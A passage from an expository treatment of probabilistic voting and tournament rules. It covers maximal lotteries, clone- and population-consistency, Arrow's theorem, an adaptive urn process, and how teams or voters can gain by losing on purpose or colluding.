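Suppose a beats every other candidate, and one voter changes the lottery by changing her ballot. A single ballot changes a margin by at most 2. The candidates she honestly ranks below a had lost to a by at least 1, so they can now beat it by at most 1. She already ranked the candidates she prefers to a above it, so she can't help them any further, and they still lose to a by at least 1. The new lottery can't lose to a on average, so it must give the candidates she likes less than a at least as much probability as the ones she likes more, and she has gained nothing.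 Nearly all large public elections have a Condorcet winner, so this protects most honest voters in the elections with the highest stakes.

Without a Condorcet winner, the protection can fail even with only three voters. One of the paper's examples is the running example with the candidates renamed. Let the voters rank the candidates b-d-c-a, c-a-b-d and a-d-b-c. All margins are 1, so every version gives a, b and c 1/3 each. If the third voter pretends to rank c above b, then c beats b, and the lottery becomes 1/3 each for a, c and d, which she prefers because her second choice, d, has replaced her third choice, b.

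In that case she had to reverse a majority, which one voter can seldom do in a large electorate. Under the margin version, she doesn't need to. Suppose four of eleven voters rank the candidates a-b-c, three b-c-a and four c-a-b. Candidate a beats b by 5, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 3, so the chances of a, b and c are 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11. If a voter whose true ranking is a-b-c submits b-a-c instead, a's win over b shrinks to 3 and each candidate has a 1/3 chance. By ranking b above her favourite, she has raised the chances of both a and b from 27% to 33% and cut the chance of c, her last choice, from 45% to 33%.

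Brandl and colleagues prove that some voter can manipulate the margin version whenever every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot and there is no *weak Condorcet winner*, meaning a candidate who loses to no one but may tie. The same holds for every version whose payoff rises strictly with the margin. The condition on rankings is hard to meet with many candidates, since five already allow 120 rankings without ties, but a large electorate choosing among three or four may well meet it. So the margin version avoids waste but is easier to manipulate than the win-loss version. If voters may rank candidates as tied, no rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can avoid both waste and manipulation in every election, even if we compare lotteries only in the cautious way.

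### What a league can use

The game and its odds can be defined without voters. Dutta and Laslier define their margins for any table in which y's entry against x is the negative of x's entry against y, and they name sport as the most familiar use. Brandl and Brandt note that maximal lotteries depend only on the pairwise margins, so even a voter with cyclic preferences causes no difficulty. A league that plays three full rounds can therefore treat each round as one voter, even if the round's results contain cycles.

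An odd number of rounds without draws also keeps every margin odd, which guarantees a single list of probabilities. Home-and-away matches don't guarantee this, because two teams that win one each end up level. Dutta and Laslier showed that margins among the teams outside the support don't affect the support, so a hopeless team can't affect the title by beating another heavily.

The argument about waste doesn't carry over to a league, because it relies on voters' preferences, and match results aren't preferences about who becomes champion. The consistency conditions that Brandl and Brandt use to single out the margin version don't carry over either, insofar as they concern merging electorates. Without these arguments, a league has little reason to prefer τ(k) = k to some other scale. Doubling every payoff doesn't affect the result, but increasing only the large ones can completely change which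 teams share the title. In the six-team example, d, e and f share it if a 3–0 win counts three times as much as a 2–1 win, while a, b and c share it if a 3–0 win counts one and a half times as much.

The protection against false ballots does not cover teams either. A voter can shift any margin by at most 2, while a team can change only the results of its own matches, but by as much as it likes. Suppose a beats b 3–0, b beats c 3–0, and c beats a 2–1. Under the margin version, team a has a 3/7 (43%) chance of winning the title. If it throws one of its matches against b and wins 2–1 instead, its chance rises to 3/5 (60%). A bigger win can therefore make a team less likely to win the title, so the margin version is not monotone. However, Dutta and Laslier prove that a bigger win can never remove a team from the support. Under the win-loss version, team a has a 1/3 chance either way, so it gains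 nothing by throwing that match.

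## What singles out maximal lotteries among the rules?

The two versions of the maximal lottery differ in how much a big win counts, but under both, adding a clone of one team doesn't change the other teams' chances. None of the other rules so far has this property. In the running example, where b and d are clones, any rule that ignores names gives a, b and c a chance of 1/3 each without d. Adding d leaves a's chance at 1/3 under the maximal lottery, but raises it to 5/12 under the Caterpillar and to 1/2 under the random-order Banks draw.

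A supporter of a may welcome this, since a has one more win than before. But the effect keeps growing with the number of clones. Suppose ten versions of b enter instead of one, all of them losing to a and beating c:

| Rule | a | The ten versions of b together | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Top Cycle Rule | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 49% | 42% | 8% |
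| Winner-stays-on Markov chain | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Random-order Banks draw | 83% | 8% | 8% |

In the Banks draw, for example, *a* wins whenever one of the ten comes first in the order, because that excludes *c*. Anyone who controls the list of entrants could therefore help *a* under one rule and the *b* camp under another. Brandl and colleagues give this as a reason to care about clones, because a planner shouldn't be able to steer the outcome by adding near-copies of an option.

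Kruger and Airiau prove that, under every rule based on a voting tree, the results among the clones don't affect anyone else's chances, so the damage comes only from the number of clones. Outsiders' chances depend on whether a clone advances from each match, but not on which clone it is.

### Dividing a group's chance

A rule is *cloning-consistent* if replacing one team with a group of clones leaves the chances of all the other teams unchanged. This doesn't restrict how the clones divide their share. Composition-consistency, which the Banks draw fails, does. If p gives the chances when a single team b stands in for the group B, and q gives the chances in a tournament among the members of B alone, a composition-consistent rule must give team x the chance

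$$p_x \ \text{ if } x \text{ is outside } B, \qquad p_b\,q_x \ \text{ if } x \text{ is in } B.$$

Thananopavarn's "Rock Paper Scissors Turtle Balloon" can be built from three teams that beat each other in a circle by replacing one of them with three clones, x, y and z, that also beat each other in a circle. The outer circle gives probability 1/3 to each of the two single teams, v and w, and 1/3 to the group of clones. The inner circle divides the group's share equally, so each clone gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Team v has a better chance with one win than x, y or z has with two because one of each clone's wins is against another clone, and such a win can only move probability from one clone to another.

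The maximal lottery always divides the chances in this way. Suppose we replace b with a group, give the group b's old chance, and divide that chance according to the group's own maximal lottery. An outsider has the same result against every member of the group, so its column total doesn't change. For a member of the group, the matches against outsiders add the same amount as they did to b's column, and the matches inside the group add a nonnegative amount. Every column therefore still passes the test for a maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues wrote their proof for vote margins, but it also works for wins and losses.

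Choosing the team with the highest probability, instead of drawing lots, removes this protection. In the five-team example, v and w would tie for first place with probability 1/3 each, and x, y and z could not win. If x had beaten both y and z, x would have the group's entire 1/3 and join the tie. So a match between two clones can decide whether v and w share first place with a third team.

The case for ignoring clones is stronger in elections than in sport. Ten similar candidates may be ten versions of one proposal, and it seems wrong for their number to affect the result. Clubs with the same results are still separate competitors, so a supporter of x could argue that three teams that all beat v deserve more between them than one team would.

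### When two electorates agree

The other condition concerns voters instead of candidates. A rule is *population-consistent* if, whenever two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too. Without this property, a planner could change the outcome by dividing the voters into districts.

The win-loss version of the maximal lottery fails the test. Take two electorates of five voters each:

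| | a's margin over b | b's margin over c | c's margin over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters rank a-b-c, one b-c-a, two c-a-b | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two voters rank a-c-b, one c-b-a, two b-a-c | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| All ten voters | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The majorities form a cycle in each electorate, but the two cycles run in opposite directions. The win-loss version gives every candidate probability 1/3 in both. But among all ten voters, a beats both rivals and wins with certainty. Every Condorcet-consistent rule that ignores candidates' names and uses only who beats whom fails on the same example, including all the rules built on the top cycle and the Banks set.

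The margin version satisfies the condition. It gives a, b and c the chances 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 in one electorate and 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 in the other, so the two electorates disagree and the condition doesn't apply to them. When two electorates agree on a lottery, the rule also selects it for the combined electorate, because the combined margins are the sums of the separate margins, and the sum of two nonnegative column totals is nonnegative.

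### Only one rule does both

Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that the margin version is the only probabilistic rule that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent. The resulting lottery can also be defined using majorities, Condorcet winners or games, although neither condition involves them.

The result also bears on an old dispute between the approaches of Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Population-consistency is the characteristic property of scoring rules such as Borda's, but Borda's rule can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries are population-consistent too, and they always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

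The theorem assumes a few background conditions. A rule may accept several lotteries when there is a tie, but some arbitrarily small change in the electorate must always leave only one. Any mixture of acceptable lotteries must also be acceptable. The rule may switch abruptly from one lottery to another only at an electorate where it accepts both. If x and y are the only candidates and everyone prefers x, then x must win.

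The proof starts with two candidates, a and b, and shows that they can't divide the chances in proportion to their votes. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a and the rule gives a a chance of λ. Now add a third candidate, c, so that those 60% rank the candidates a-b-c and the other 40% rank them c-b-a. Candidates b and c are next to each other on every ballot, so they are clones, and a should have the chance λ against the pair. But a and b are also next to each other on every ballot. Treated as a pair, they have the chance λ against c, and a should get the fraction λ of that. Therefore

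$$\lambda = \lambda^2,$$

and λ must be 0 or 1. A proportional rule would have to give a both 60% and 36%. With the other conditions, this forces majority rule whenever there are only two candidates.

Brandl and colleagues next show that a Condorcet winner must be acceptable when all possible rankings are almost equally common in the electorate. They break the electorate into parts in which that candidate has a clone or ties with everyone, and then merge the parts.

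Suppose that a rule accepts some lottery that isn't maximal. Adding clones can split its unequal chances into equal ones, so that a candidate with a chance of 2/5 becomes two clones with 1/5 each. Merging copies of the electorate, with the names of equally likely candidates swapped between copies, evens out the margins. Brandl and colleagues use these steps to find a region of electorates, surrounding the one in which all rankings are equally common, where the rule accepts an equal draw among the same two or more candidates. In part of this region there is a Condorcet winner, whom the rule must also accept. The rule then accepts two different lotteries throughout that part, which contradicts the assumption that ties are exceptional. So the rule can accept only maximal lotteries, and a continuity argument shows that it must accept all of them.

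### Why a list of co-winners can't do the same

A rule that names co-winners instead of assigning probabilities can't meet both conditions if ties are to be rare. If it names everyone with a positive chance in the margin version, it names a, b and c for each of the two electorates of five voters. Population-consistency would then keep b and c among the co-winners for all ten voters, although a beats both. The lotteries avoid this problem because they show that one electorate favours c and the other b.

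Brandl and colleagues turn this difficulty into an impossibility theorem. They describe six electorates with three candidates, and in each one the two conditions force a and b to be co-winners. In one of them, the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b are equally common, so symmetry makes all three candidates co-winners. Mixing the six electorates in every possible proportion produces a full region in which a and b always tie. In a 2026 follow-up, Brandl and Brandt prove the same impossibility with the weaker condition of cloning-consistency.

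A rule can escape the theorem if it may return a long list of winners. For example, the rule that keeps every candidate except those whom all voters rank below some other candidate meets both conditions, but it hardly narrows the field in a large electorate. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that co-winner rules also cannot satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet-consistency. With three candidates, the conflict already appears in electorates of at most nine voters.

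### What the theorem needs

The original theorem describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In their follow-up, Brandl and Brandt count individual voters, as most of the field does. They replace the rule about exceptional ties with the requirement that one additional voter can always break a tie. They also allow irrational probabilities and assume a weaker form of continuity: if a lottery is the only acceptable one no matter how many copies of an electorate join some fixed group of voters, it must be acceptable for that electorate alone.

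Most of the assumptions are indispensable, because dropping any one of them lets in another rule:

| Assumption dropped | A rule that then qualifies |
|---|---|
| Population-consistency | The maximal lottery with every margin cubed |
| Composition-consistency | Draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice |
| A single voter's preference between two candidates must not count against her favourite | The maximal lottery after reversing every ballot |
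| One more voter can break any tie | Accept every lottery, always |
| Continuity | Accept only the interior of the set of maximal lotteries |
| Mixtures of acceptable lotteries are acceptable | Accept only maximal lotteries with rational probabilities |

Drawing a ballot at random is the most serious rival. It is population-consistent and even cloning-consistent, but it divides the share of a group of clones in a questionable way. Suppose two of six voters rank the candidates a-d-b, one ranks them a-b-d, and three rank them b-d-a. Candidates b and d are clones. If they stood alone, a random ballot would elect d one time in three. With a in the race, d has no chance, because nobody ranks d first. Composition-consistency would give d a third of the pair's 1/2. If we require only cloning-consistency, we can still rule out the random ballot by adding that a candidate who loses to nobody must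 be acceptable. Brandl and Brandt show that this again leaves only the maximal lottery, provided that rational lotteries determine the rule's answers.

They leave one question open, which is whether the theorem needs the assumption that duplicating every voter changes nothing.

The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of possible candidates, even though each election has finitely many. The proof repeatedly adds clones, and a fixed upper limit can leave too few of them. For any limit of five or more, Brandl and Brandt construct a rule that meets all their conditions but sometimes accepts additional lotteries with irrational probabilities. For any limit of four or more, another rule sometimes rejects a maximal lottery. These exceptions matter little in practice because, even with a limit, every lottery that a qualifying rule accepts must be close to a maximal one.

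Cubing the margins violates population-consistency only when there are at least four candidates. When three candidates beat one another in a circle, each candidate's chance is proportional to the cube of the margin between the other two. If two electorates produce the same chances, their margins must therefore be in the same proportions. The combined electorate's margins are then in those proportions too, so it also produces the same chances.

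### One round robin has nothing to merge

The theorem is about elections, and it singles out the margin version. In a single round robin every margin is 1, so both versions give the same odds. But population-consistency can't rule out the Caterpillar or any other rule there, because there is no second set of results to merge with the first.

A league that plays several rounds could apply the idea to the two halves of its season. Suppose each pair meets three times in each half. In the autumn, a beats b 3–0, b beats c 2–1 and c beats a 2–1. In the spring, a beats c 3–0, c beats b 2–1 and b beats a 2–1. These are the margins of the two electorates above. The win-loss version gives each team a 1/3 chance of the title after either half, but over the whole season it makes a the champion with certainty, because a leads both rivals 4–2. Few fans would object to that, so the failure seems less troubling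 in sport than in theory.

The win-loss version still satisfies the conditions that make sense for a single tournament. It is Condorcet-consistent and composition-consistent. The lottery also stays the same when a team with zero probability withdraws, because that team contributed nothing to the other teams' column totals.

In a group of four, any rule that ignores names, is Condorcet-consistent and is composition-consistent must agree with the maximal lottery. If a team is undefeated, it wins. If three teams form a circle and all beat the fourth, those three are clones, so one of them must win by Condorcet-consistency, and each has a 1/3 chance by symmetry. The only other possibility is the running example, where treating the clones b and d as one team again leads to 1/3 each for a, b and c.

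This agreement no longer holds with five teams. Suppose the teams are numbered 1 to 5, and each beats every higher-numbered team except the next one, to which it loses. No group of two, three or four of these teams consists of clones, so composition-consistency doesn't restrict the odds. The maximal lottery gives teams 1, 2 and 3 a chance of 1/3 each, but a rule could use the Caterpillar's odds for this tournament and still treat clones correctly in others.

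For larger fields, *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* has a theorem about rules that choose a set of co-winners. It covers rules that are stable and composition-consistent, never drop a chosen team for turning a defeat into a win, and choose every team when all have equally many wins. The rule that always chooses every team meets these conditions, but the unique most discriminating rule that meets them is the bipartisan set, which is the support of the win-loss maximal lottery.

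This theorem uses only wins and losses, so it applies directly to a round robin. However, it determines only which teams may win, not their probabilities of winning. An equal draw from the bipartisan set would bring back the problem with clones. In the tournament of v, w, x, y and z, each team would get 1/5, so the three clones would have 3/5 together instead of 1/3. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) notes that the bipartisan set is composition-consistent, but an equal draw from a composition-consistent set need not be.

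### A way around Arrow's theorem

Another way to single out the margin version starts from the best-known impossibility theorem in the field. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied ways to combine voters' rankings into a single collective ranking. He required that if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too. He also required that the collective comparison between x and y depend only on how voters compare x and y, a condition known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

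*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) changes two parts of this set-up. The options now include all lotteries, and collective preferences may contain cycles. A cyclic preference can still have a best option, because when three candidates form a cycle, the lottery that gives each an equal chance loses to none of them. The paper also requires the rule to treat all voters alike.

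If there are at least four candidates and voters may rank them in any way, the conditions can hold only if each voter uses pairwise comparison, which means she prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the winner she ranks higher. With at least five candidates, only one collective preference then satisfies the conditions. It ranks one lottery above another if a randomly chosen voter is more likely to prefer a candidate drawn from the first to one drawn from the second than the reverse. The best lotteries under this collective preference are exactly the maximal lotteries of the margin version.

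Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who rank four proposals, A to D, for dividing a national budget. Of the delegates, 25 rank them A-B-C-D, 20 rank them B-A-C-D, 45 rank them C-A-D-B and 10 rank them D-B-C-A. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B probability 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D zero, and these probabilities stay the same if D is withdrawn. Averaging the proposals with these probabilities as weights gives a single budget with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military.

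This requires a restrictive view of what voters want. A voter who ranks the candidates a-b-c-d must be indifferent between c and an even mixture of a and d, however much she dislikes d. Her preferences over lotteries can also be cyclic even though her ranking isn't. She prefers c for certain to a lottery with 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, because c is better three times out of five. She prefers that lottery to one with 3/5 on b and 2/5 on d, because it gives the better candidate with probability 10/25 and the worse one with probability 9/25. And she prefers this last lottery to c for certain, because b comes up three times out of five.

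Anyone who considers such cycles irrational will reject the premise, and Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies again. Brandl and Brandt reply that cycles are harmless as long as every set of options has a best element. They also cite experiments in which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna (2018) found significant evidence that people compare lotteries in this way.

### An urn that finds the odds

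The adaptive urn process arrives at the maximal lottery without any list of conditions. An official can also run it on a league's recorded results by drawing two balls and looking up which of the two teams won their match, instead of asking a voter. The balls can start in any proportions.

If $p_x$ is team x's share of the balls, an ordinary round changes the number of x's balls on average by

$$2p_x\,\big(\text{share of teams that } x \text{ beat} - \text{share of teams that beat } x\big).$$

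In the running example with equal shares, a and b each gain an eighth of a ball per round on average, and c and d each lose an eighth. As a's share grows, c wins more often and recovers, which slows a's growth. Once a, b and c have about a third of the balls each, their gains and losses roughly cancel. A d ball is still twice as likely to be drawn with a ball that beats it as with one it beats, so d's share keeps shrinking.

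Without the occasional random relabelling, the shares in an idealised urn with infinitely many balls would keep circling around the maximal lottery, and in a real urn chance would eventually eliminate all teams but one. Relabelling pulls the shares towards equality, which makes them spiral inward. It also shifts the point where they settle slightly away from the maximal lottery, so it should be rare. But if it is too rare for the size of the urn, all the balls will carry the same name most of the time.

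Brandl and Brandt prove that the two requirements are compatible. For any tolerance, if the relabelling rate is small enough and the urn is large enough for that rate, the shares stay within the tolerance of a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds. The winners of the rounds also appear in nearly those proportions.

In elections, the urn approaches the margin version if a randomly chosen voter picks between the two balls, and the win-loss version if the majority result decides. One of Brandl and Brandt's simulations has 900 voters and three candidates, one of whom, the Condorcet winner, beats each rival by 600 votes to 300. With 50 balls and random relabelling in 2% of rounds, the Condorcet winner held at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By round 177, only 160 voters had answered a question. Circles take much longer. For an electorate of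 900 whose maximal lottery is 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, Brandl and Brandt used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds.

Small changes to the procedure can stop it from working. If the official adds a new ball with the winner's name instead of relabelling the loser's, the shares no longer converge when teams beat one another in a circle. Laslier and Laslier found that drawing three balls at a time fixes this. The new ball goes to the team that beat the other two, or to one of the three at random if no team did.

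Biologists have studied almost the same process. Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine (2011) simulated species that compete in pairs, with the superior species replacing the inferior one. In populations of 25,000, the proportions of the species fluctuated around the optimal strategy of the corresponding game. Their model had no random relabelling, so only one species would survive in the long run.

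An urn is a poor way to run a league, because the league already has all its results and can compute the exact odds with a linear program. The urn suits a group that decides repeatedly and whose members come and go, because nobody has to submit a full ranking and the shares of balls start moving towards the new maximal lottery whenever preferences change. A voter who cares only about the current round does best to choose honestly between the two balls she draws, but one who thinks further ahead may gain by relabelling the ball she prefers.

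## Can one team, or two together, gain by losing on purpose?

At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton doubles pairs for trying to lose. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) recounts that all four had already qualified for the knockout stage, which followed round-robin groups of four. An upset had left one of the best pairs in the world with a low seed, and a worse group result would have delayed having to play them.

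At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany played Austria in the last match of a group from which two teams advanced. Algeria had already finished its matches, with two wins and a defeat. West Germany needed to win to advance, and Austria needed to avoid a heavy defeat, so a narrow West German win would put both through. West Germany scored early, both sides more or less stopped playing, and Algeria was eliminated. Nobody ever proved that the teams had agreed to this. World Cup organisers now schedule the last two matches of each group at the same time, so that teams know less about which result they need.

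Both scandals happened in two-stage tournaments. Schneider and colleagues cite Marc Pauly, who traced the problem to the group stage and showed that redesigning the knockout stage alone cannot fix it. A round robin with a single winner is simpler, but a team may still be tempted to lose on purpose, either alone or in collusion with another team.

### Losing alone

A monotone rule removes the badminton pairs' incentive to lose on purpose, because losing a match never raises a team's chance of winning the tournament. By the arguments given with each rule, the monotone rules include the Caterpillar, the Bracket, Death Match, the Iterative Condorcet Rule and the random-order Banks draw, which gives the same odds as King of the Hill.

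The Top Cycle Rule is monotone too. Suppose x throws a match and stays in the top cycle. Before the throw, every other member z had a chain of wins leading to x, in which z beat some team, that team beat another, and so on until one beat x. The chain contains no match that x won, so it remains intact and z also stays in the top cycle. The top cycle therefore loses no members, and x's equal share of the probability cannot increase.

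For the winner-stays-on chain, x's share is one divided by the average number of rounds from one round with x as champion to the next. Suppose x beats y instead of losing. Then x keeps the title when y challenges it, instead of having to win it back, and takes the title at once when it challenges y. Neither change makes x wait longer to be champion again, so its share cannot fall.

Maximal lotteries are not monotone in either version. In the previous three-team example for the margin version, team a raised its chance of winning from 43% to 60% by beating b 2–1 instead of 3–0. The win-loss version ignores that difference, but Schvartzman and colleagues found a tournament in which a team raises its chance from 1/5 to 1/3 by throwing a match.

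The same jump occurs in a league of six that is easy to check by hand. Teams 1 to 5 stand in a circle and each beats the next two. Team 6 beats only 2 and 4. The maximal lottery gives teams 1 to 5 a chance of 1/5 each and team 6 none, since a team drawn from the circle beats it three times out of five. Now team 1 throws its match against team 6. The new lottery gives teams 1 and 3 a chance of 1/3 each, teams 4, 5 and 6 a chance of 1/9 each, and team 2 none:

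| Opponent | Lost to | Beat | Drawn team beats it | Drawn team loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| **2** | 1, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| **4** | 2, 3, 6 | 1, 5 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| **5** | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 6 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| **6** | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The lottery now gives team 6 some chance of being drawn. Team 3 beat team 6, so team 3 becomes a stronger choice in the tournament game. Among the teams that can be drawn, only team 1 beat team 3, so the lottery has to draw team 1 more often, even though team 1 has just lost.

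The smallest league in which a team can gain by losing on purpose has six teams. By Dutta and Laslier's result on the support, a team with no chance cannot acquire one by losing, and a team with a 1/3 chance can improve it only by being undefeated. These facts rule out a gain in leagues of up to four teams. With five teams, the remaining cases are teams with a 1/5 or 1/9 chance, and throwing a match leaves any such team with no chance.

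#### What a win does guarantee

Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker condition: if x improves its result against y, x's chance cannot fall *relative to y's*. To prove it, let M be the old payoff matrix and M′ the new one, in which x's payoff against y is higher by δ. Going from a defeat to a win gives δ = 2. Let p and p′ be the corresponding maximal lotteries. Under the old results p doesn't lose to p′ on average, and under the new results p′ doesn't lose to p:

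$$p^{T}Mp' \ge 0, \qquad p'^{T}M'p \ge 0.$$

If we add the two, every match except the one between x and y contributes equal and opposite amounts and cancels. What remains is

$$\delta\,(p'_x\,p_y - p'_y\,p_x) \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'_x}{p'_y} \ge \frac{p_x}{p_y}$$

whenever both denominators are positive. The proof works for any payoffs, so it covers wins and losses as well as margins.

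The inequality also implies that if a team raises its own chance of winning the tournament by throwing a match, it raises its opponent's chance too, by at least the same factor if the opponent had any chance before. In the margin example, a's and b's chances both rise by a factor of 7/5, and c's falls. This is less reassuring, because two teams that both gain would hardly need to bargain.

### Two kinds of deal

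Altman and Kleinberg distinguish two standards for how well a rule resists deals in which two teams fix their match. A rule is *Pareto non-manipulable* if no such deal can raise one team's chance of winning the tournament without lowering the other's. This is enough if each team cares only about its own chance. A rule is *strongly non-manipulable* if no deal can raise the two teams' combined chance. The stronger condition matters when one team can compensate the other, for example by sharing the prize money, or when both have the same sponsor.

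In the running example, the Caterpillar gives a a 5/12 chance of winning the tournament and c a 1/4 chance. If c deliberately loses its match to a, then a is undefeated and certain to win. Their combined chance rises from 2/3 to 1, but c's own chance falls to 0, so c will want something in return. The deal violates the strong condition but not the Pareto one.

Altman and Kleinberg prove that the Caterpillar, the Iterative Condorcet Rule and the Top Cycle Rule are Pareto non-manipulable for pairs. Under the first two, a team in the top cycle always lowers its chance of winning by throwing a match, and a match between two teams outside the top cycle doesn't change any team's chance. The winner-stays-on chain and Death Match are non-manipulable in this sense for the same reason. In Death Match, suppose a top-cycle team x beats y. Chains of wins lead from x to every other team, so there is some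 chance that each team is eliminated by one closer to x along such a chain, and that x eliminates y. If x throws its match to y, it loses this route to the title and gains no other.

Other rules fail the Pareto test, and the running example is enough to see it:

| Rule | Thrown match | Thrower's chance | Opponent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Single Elimination Bracket | d loses to c | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1/3 |
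| King of the Hill, random-order Banks draw | d loses to c | 0 → 0 | 1/4 → 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | a loses to d | 1/3 → 1/3 | 0 → 1/3 |
| PageRank | a loses to d | 4/13 → 4/13 | 2/13 → 3/13 |

The PageRank case comes from Pennock and colleagues, who also use other tournaments to show that the Bracket and King of the Hill fail. They leave open whether PageRank is monotone. Team d's position under the Bracket and King of the Hill is the awkward one for organisers, because d has no chance of the title whatever it does in that match and so has no sporting reason to refuse to help c.

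### At least one third

The strong condition is out of reach for any Condorcet-consistent rule. Call the rise in a pair's combined chance its *joint gain*. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The three pairs have combined chances that add up to

$$(p_a+p_b)+(p_b+p_c)+(p_c+p_a) = 2,$$

so at least one pair has 2/3 or less. Whichever pair it is, one of its members lost only to the other. If the other team throws that match, its partner is undefeated and a Condorcet-consistent rule must give it the title. The pair's joint gain is at least 1/3. Larger leagues don't escape, because any number of further teams can lose to all three.

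A rule that never uses chance does much worse on this example. If it gives the title to a, then b and c have no chance of winning, and b can make c champion by losing to c. Their joint gain is 1, and b gives up nothing. Giving the three teams equal chances cuts the joint gain to a third.

#### Letting an undefeated team lose

The other option is to drop Condorcet-consistency. Altman and Kleinberg give the example of a rule that draws one match at random and crowns its winner. Each team's chance of taking the title is then proportional to its number of wins. If two teams fix the match between them, one win moves from one team to the other, so their combined chance stays the same. However, an undefeated team wins the title with probability only 2/n, which is 1/3 in a league of six.

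A rule that no pair of teams can exploit can give an undefeated team more than a 2/n chance of winning, but not enough to satisfy many fans. The three-team cycle limits that chance to 2/3. If an undefeated team wins with probability α and no pair can gain by fixing its match, each pair in the cycle must already have a combined chance of at least α. The three pairs' combined chances add up to at most 2, so α can be at most 2/3. Altman and Kleinberg used linear programming to compute the best possible values for small leagues. With six teams, an undefeated team can have up to a 62% chance if the rule always names a champion, or 65% if it may leave the title vacant.

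For four teams, a rule that may leave the title vacant reaches 2/3 exactly. An undefeated team wins with probability 2/3, and otherwise the title stays vacant. If three teams beat one another in a circle and all beat the fourth, each of the three wins with probability 1/3. In the running example, the rule uses the Caterpillar's odds. There, c could make a undefeated by losing to it on purpose, but the two would gain nothing, because their combined chance is already 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3. The rule is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine a league leaving the title vacant when a team is unbeaten.

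### One team that can stop the favourite

Under some Condorcet-consistent rules, two teams can raise their joint chance of winning by much more than the minimum of 1/3. Schneider and colleagues show this with the tournament of the star and its nemesis, which they call *superman* and *kryptonite*. If the nemesis throws its only win, the star is undefeated and must be chosen, so the pair gains the total probability the rule had given the other n − 2 teams.

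| Rule | Joint gain with n teams | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Cycle Rule | 1 − 2/n | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | 1/2 − 1/(n(n − 1)) | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| Winner-stays-on Markov chain | (n − 2)/(2n − 3) | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 1/2 − (n − 2)/(n(n − 1)) | 33% | 39% | 48% |
| Maximal lottery | 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Randomized Death Match | 2(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)) | 33% | 21% | 3% |
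| Randomized Single Elimination Bracket | 1/(n − 1), if n is a power of 2 | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| King of the Hill, random-order Banks draw | 1/n | 25% | 13% | 2% |

The Caterpillar's entry needs a correction to the published theorem, which has n − 3 where its proof has n − 2. The proof is right, because the star's chance of 1/2 − 1/(n(n − 1)) and the nemesis's chance of 1/n add up to 1/2 + (n − 2)/(n(n − 1)). With three teams, the corrected bound is 1/3, as symmetry requires, while the printed one is 1/2. Pennock and colleagues repeat the printed bound in a table, though the chances they recompute agree with the proof.

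Each figure is only a lower bound on that rule's worst case. Because of the three-team cycle, every rule in the table allows a joint gain of at least 1/3 in some tournament, even if its figure here is lower.

The worst example for counting wins is a different one. Suppose an odd number n of teams are arranged in a circle and each beats the (n − 1)/2 teams that follow it, so all have the same number of wins. Each team belongs to two pairs of neighbours, so the n pairs' combined chances of winning the title add up to 2, and some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/n. If the first team in that pair deliberately loses to the second, the second has one more win than any other team and wins the title outright. The pair's joint gain is therefore at least 1 − 2/n, whatever the tie-break. If n is even, n − 1 teams can form the circle and the remaining team can lose to everyone, which gives a joint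 gain of at least 1 − 2/(n − 1).

With five teams, fixing a single match can add 60 percentage points to a pair's combined chance of winning, and with nineteen it can add 89. In the nineteen-team case, the new champion has lost eight of its 18 matches. A maximal lottery does better on the five-team circle, where throwing any match lowers the pair's combined chance from 2/5 to 1/3.

### Why the random bracket stops at one third

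Schneider and colleagues proved that the joint gain under the Bracket never exceeds 1/3, the lowest limit possible for a Condorcet-consistent rule. Their proof compares individual draws.

Suppose team j would beat team i but might lose to it on purpose. In a draw where the two never meet, this changes nothing. If they do meet, throwing the match can help the pair only if j would otherwise beat i and later lose to another team. Such a draw is called *bad*. In a bad draw, throwing the match raises the pair's chance of winning the tournament from 0 to at most 1. Each bad draw can be matched with two draws that aren't bad, without using any of them twice, so at most a third of all draws can be bad.

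We find the two partners of a bad draw by considering the opponents j would face after i if j kept winning. Let k be the last of these opponents that beat j, and suppose i and j meet in round h. Each of i, j and k reaches that round by winning its own block of the draw, and the three blocks have equal size.

- Exchange i's block with k's. Now j meets k in round h and goes out, so it never plays i.
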